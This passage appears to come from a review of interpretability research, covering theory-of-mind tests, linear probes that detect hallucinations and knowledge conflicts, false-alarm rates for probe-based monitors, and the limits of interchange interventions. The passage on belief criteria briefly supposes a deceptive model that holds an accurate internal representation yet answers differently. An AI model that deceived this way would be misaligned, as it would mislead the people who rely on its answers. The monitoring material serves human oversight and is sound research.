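GPT-4o's predictions of actions were often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred from the same actions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skills do not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

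The low correlation for actions may partly reflect the scenarios, since waiting another 85 minutes is arguably much more of a burden than walking 50 steps. That would not explain why GPT-4o's inferences about desires barely matched. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from May 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

The study did not examine activations, but its results fit the limited scope of the mechanisms found so far. Lookbacks and value slots can store what a character believes and retrieve it when a question requires it. Steele and colleagues did not test whether models use the stored belief to predict actions, and neither mechanism represents what a character wants. A model could therefore have a general way to keep beliefs separate from reality but lack a general account of why people act as they do.

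## When a decoded signal supports a diagnosis

Tracing a mechanism, as the studies of lookbacks and routers did, takes far more work than training a probe, and some purposes, such as diagnosis, do not require it. A probe can help diagnose a conflict between a document and what the model learned in training, for example, if its signal keeps predicting the conflict on new data. A doctor can likewise recognise measles by the rash, although the rash does not cause the fever. Concluding that the model represents a property also requires evidence that the model uses the signal.

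In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the meanings of "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. At the first, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could read it. At the third level, the system actually uses the information. A linear probe provides evidence for the first two levels but not the third. For example, Balogh and Jelasity decoded boards from the last layer of their chess models, and these boards ruled out most of the illegal moves that the models still played.

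### The premises of a diagnosis

Suppose a company runs a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, and it wants a probe to pick out the answers that a person should check. Its case for the probe rests on four premises:

1. The labels used to train the probe record the property that the company cares about.
2. The probe predicts this property better than a classifier that receives only the text.
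3. It keeps doing so when the prompts or topics change, and the method also works on other models.
4. It reveals something that the model's output does not already show.

The three bodies of research support these premises unevenly:

| Premise | Knowledge and its source | World states | Characters' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | NQ-Swap studies count altered passages as conflicts even if the model never knew the answer | A program computes the exact Othello board | The story settles what the character believes |
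| Better than text alone | AttriWiki probe 0.94–0.96, text classifiers 0.65–0.68 | Othello probe 99%, baseline that ignores colour changes 81% | Oracle probes reach 95% even in a tiny model, which suggests shallow cues |
| Stable under change | Conflict probe near chance on other models' false answers | Propositional probe falls from 0.99 on simple sentences to 0.78 on Spanish stories | An unrelated extra statement lowers accuracy |
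| Adds to the output | The answer looks the same whether it came from the document or from memory | Propositional probe stays at 0.76 or above under a misleading instruction, while answers fall to about 0.5 | Probe about 80% accurate, Llama-2-13B's answers about 50% |

The second premise matters in practice because the company can make the diagnosis without access to the model's activations if a text classifier does as well as the probe.

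The table also shows that labels are most reliable where a probe is least needed. For example, a program can label an Othello board, which makes the probe unnecessary. A probe would be most useful when the document and the model's memory agree, but then nobody can check the label independently. Propositional probes fall between these cases, because a person or a second model can check the result by reading the same text.

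### Hallucination probes on new data

Hallucination probes are a good test of the last two premises because researchers have compared them with many alternatives and tried them outside their training data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The models read factual or hallucinated answers included in the input rather than writing their own. The researchers trained a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, on the activation at the last token. At the best layer, its AUROC averaged 0.952 across the nine model-dataset pairs.

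None of twelve more complicated probes did better than the linear one. These included probes that track changes across layers and others that first reduce the activation to a few dimensions. A probe with a hidden layer differed from the linear one by at most 0.002. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for models compressed to use less memory, where the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.01 across twelve combinations. On tasks like these, there is little reason to use anything more complex than a linear probe.

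Lee and colleagues argue that a single direction dominates the signal. This direction is the mean shift,

δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(factual),

where each μ is the average activation of one class. Scoring examples only by their position along δ gave an AUROC of 0.834. When the researchers removed δ from the activations, detection fell to 0.499, which they take as proof that the direction is necessary. But a logistic regression would fall to chance on any dataset after this step. Removing δ gives both classes the same average, and the best weights for a logistic regression are then all zero. The 0.834 is more informative. It shows that one direction achieves much of the probe's performance, and that the rest depends on other directions.

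The researchers also checked whether the probes relied on superficial features. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, and probes trained on random labels performed at chance. Neither control tests whether true and false answers differ in their wording. Testing that would require a classifier that takes the words as input.

The probes' main weakness appeared when the data changed. The mean-shift directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. For example, hallucinations that occur when a model lacks knowledge may differ from those that exaggerate what a document states. Differences in style between the datasets could also explain the low similarity.

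A small pilot experiment came closer to a monitor's task, which is to read answers the model writes itself. The researchers took the direction they had found with prewritten answers to TruthfulQA questions and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance, whereas a probe trained and tested on prewritten answers reached 0.943. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because they transferred only the mean-shift direction and not the full probe. Still, a high score on prewritten answers is evidently a poor guide to how well a monitor will work.

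A company would therefore need labelled examples from its own system. Lee and colleagues report that a modest number is enough to adapt their probes to a new dataset. In training, scoring every layer and fitting five probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. The finished probes use activations that the model computes anyway.

### What the output already shows

A probe is only worth having if it works better than simpler signals from the model's output, such as agreement between samples. If a model answers the same question eight times and gives eight different answers, most of them must be wrong. In the study of compressed models, the best probe's AUROC was at least 0.367 higher than that of the best sampling method in every combination. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, no sampling method in that study can have scored above 0.633, and almost any probe would look good compared with methods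 that weak.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set a harder test, using questions about numbers in companies' financial filings. Wang sampled eight answers to each question from each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and kept the cases in which all eight agreed. On the FinQA benchmark, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. Agreement cannot separate them from the correct answers, because all eight samples agreed in both cases. Wang also tested other output-level signals, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The best of these reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for linear probes on the residual stream.

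This is better evidence for the fourth premise than most comparisons between probes and answers, because it concerns errors that the output gives little sign of. It also suggests a more realistic estimate of the benefit. The probes clearly beat the alternatives, but an AUROC of 0.77 means they rated the correct answer as riskier in nearly a quarter of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Part of their advantage may come from being trained on labelled examples.

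### Rare conflicts and false alarms

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a conflict probe has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of answers that involve a conflict, and 90% specificity, meaning it leaves 90% of the others alone. If 2% of answers involve a conflict, the results for 10,000 answers would be:

| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
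| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are correct, or about 16%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)),

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the share of answers with a conflict (the base rate). NQ-Swap pairs every conflicting passage with an agreeing one, so its base rate is 50%, and the same probe would be right in 90% of its alarms there. AUROC does not show this difference, because it does not depend on the base rate at all.

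Whether 16% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A system that blocked every flagged answer would block more than five harmless ones for each real conflict. If people review the flagged answers, they find 90% of the conflicts by reading less than 12% of the traffic. Only 0.2% of the answers without an alarm involve a conflict, a lower rate than in the traffic as a whole.

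At the same sensitivity, the probe would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half of the answers it flags to involve a conflict. A second check could also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, 62% of the answers flagged by both would involve a conflict. A second probe on the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so the check should use different evidence, such as a search for another document.

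A weaker probe can produce more reliable alarms if the problem it detects is more common. Suppose 20% of a model's confident answers are wrong, roughly as on FinQA, and a probe has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. An AUROC of 0.77 allows about these rates if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Then 37% of the probe's alarms would be correct, more than twice the share for the 90% probe in the first example. Wang recommends such probes for choosing which financial answers people should review, which seems sensible given these error rates.

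Monitoring every token makes false alarms much more frequent. The token-level probe by Tang and colleagues wrongly flagged 11.3% of the tokens that had no conflict. At that rate, it would raise about 56 false alarms in a 500-token text that contained no conflict. A monitor would have to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision, and its designers would need to measure that decision's error rate separately.

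### When a signal counts as a representation

None of this requires the model to use the signal. Harding (2023) sets a stricter standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Under that standard, a pattern of activity represents a property when the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

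The edits to Othello-GPT illustrate all three. The decoded board carried information about the game, and changing it changed the predicted moves. After an edit, the model misrepresented the real board, and this error explains its moves.

The third condition is hard to meet if a representation is only a state that carries information. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image. The person reaches to the wrong side, but their brain states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Calling these states wrong requires a standard for what they are supposed to indicate. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the proposal that training provides this standard. On this view, internal states have a function because training preserves them for their useful effects. A state that occurs in the wrong situation fails to perform its function.

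The 2025 paper *Representation in large language models* keeps versions of Harding's first two conditions but drops the third. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representations does not need to mention errors.

The condition is useful in probe studies, even if philosophers could do without it. When a probe gives the wrong result, either the probe has misread the activation or the model has represented the situation wrongly. The model's behaviour can help show which. If a probe wrongly indicates that Noor knows about the almond milk, and the model also predicts that she will warn a customer with a nut allergy, the model has probably represented the situation wrongly. If the model predicts that she will serve the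 drink as usual, the probe is more likely to have misread the activation.

### Criteria for belief

Finding a representation in a model is not enough to show that the model believes something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for judging whether an internal state that marks statements as true or false counts as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

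- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about facts that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together, so that it does not mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It also covers combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, as people rely on their beliefs, to determine its output.

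High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical dataset. Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, and nearly all settled facts are also widely accepted and easy to verify online. A probe could learn one of those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein demonstrated the problem with probes that Azaria and Mitchell had developed to detect true statements. The original data contained no negations. On a dataset of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even after some training on other negated sentences.

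Laubrock's probes separated true and false negated statements about cities almost perfectly, so the earlier probes' failure does not show that models stop representing truth when a sentence contains "not". Those probes had apparently learned a property that matched truth only in sentences without negation.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Burns and colleagues used this idea to find a truth direction without labels. However, a direction that tracks "most people in the West believe this" can be almost as coherent as one that tracks "this is true", and Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method also failed on negated sentences.

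A uniform signal for truth would let researchers read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they do not know, but the evidence for one is mixed at best. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Lee, Seo and Lim found nearly unrelated hallucination directions in different datasets, which also suggests that the signal is not uniform, although those directions may also reflect style. Herrmann and Levinstein do not rule out that a better decoding method would reveal a uniform signal.

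Whether a model uses a belief is the hardest criterion to test, because its output also depends on its goal. A truthful model and a deceptive one both benefit from an accurate representation of where the Eiffel Tower is, but they answer differently. Researchers can change the decoded truth value and check whether the model's true-or-false judgements change with it, but this tests only one of the many tasks that a belief should affect.

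These criteria concern the model's own beliefs, not its representation of what a character believes, so they apply to the claim by Zhu and colleagues that Mistral-7B represents its "own belief" about Noor's milk. The oracle probe's 97.8% accuracy is evidence that the first criterion is met, if a statement-only baseline does clearly worse. It doesn't show whether the probe gives opposite results for "contains oat milk" and "does not contain oat milk", or whether it works outside BigToM. Steele and colleagues are more cautious and don't say whether their belief router meets the criteria.

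### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Both standards depend on evidence that the model uses a signal, and much of that evidence comes from interchange interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that these interventions can succeed even when the model does nothing like what the researchers suppose.

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before it swaps coordinates, but the definition behind the method allows any invertible function φ. The researcher applies φ to both activations, swaps some coordinates, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. Using a non-linear φ would be reasonable if models encode some properties non-linearly.

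Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map φ between an algorithm and a network can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists for every pair that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables and give the right answers on the task.

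The reason is clearest if the map is a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, the map can identify both inputs from the swapped coordinates, look up the algorithm's answer after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. The swap succeeds every time, but the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. A powerful probe that computes a property itself has the same problem.

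The researchers demonstrated this with sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. When the task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, complex maps reached over 80% on an untrained network.

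Rotations gave more sensible results in Pythia-410M, where their success rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but cannot justify preferring rotations in general. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss properties that a model encodes non-linearly, but success is uninformative if they allow any map.

### Generalisation as the test

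The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the same experiments, the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names therefore exposes a map that depends on the names it was trained on.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a more general reply on this idea. They accept the theorem, and even that every such network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in situations nobody has tested.

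Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. Suppose the explanation is that the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. The same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, so if the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that the method can support such predictions for language models. Variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

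This reply means that a successful swap doesn't settle the matter, and it doesn't specify how different the new inputs have to be. But it gives researchers a definite result to report, namely how far a map works beyond the data used to find it. By this standard, the belief-reality directions that also worked for paintings and hypotheticals have more support than they would from success on the original sentences alone.

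### Spurious success with linear maps

Using only linear maps does not remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet they found a linear map for Pythia-1B under which swapping the supposed gender variable strongly shifted the verb.

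A two-number activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second number determines the verb, which is plural if the number is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the man's activation is (−1, −0.5) and the woman's is (1, −0.5). A researcher then copies the component along the direction (1, 1) from the woman's activation into the man's. The woman's activation minus the man's is (2, 0), and the component of this difference along (1, 1) is (1, 1). Adding that to the man's activation gives (0, 0.5), and because the second number is now positive, the model writes "are".

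The swap links a real difference between the inputs to a direction that really does control the output, but the model itself does not connect the two. The researchers call the result a parasite feature and prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever the inputs are well separated along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

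The rule about gender is implausible, but other parasites are plausible enough to mislead. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so you carry a one. A linear map appeared to locate this carried one in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually had the expected effect. But removing the two dimensions identified by the map lowered the model's accuracy on sums with a carry only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely relied on them, unless it compensated for the loss.

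Plotting the activations offers another check. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space found by the map and recorded the output at each. With the parasite features, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

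Steele and colleagues guarded against spurious maps by using only linear ones and comparing every effect with that of random directions. Their belief and reality routers also passed the removal test that the carried router failed.

The linear edits to Othello-GPT are less vulnerable for another reason. Distributed alignment search chooses its directions by checking whether swaps produce the desired outputs, so it can learn any shortcut that produces them. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained only to read the board, not to change the model's moves. A probe direction could still control something unrelated, as *Parasite Features* points out, but such a coincidence is unlikely to make the model follow the rules of Othello after edits to so many different squares.
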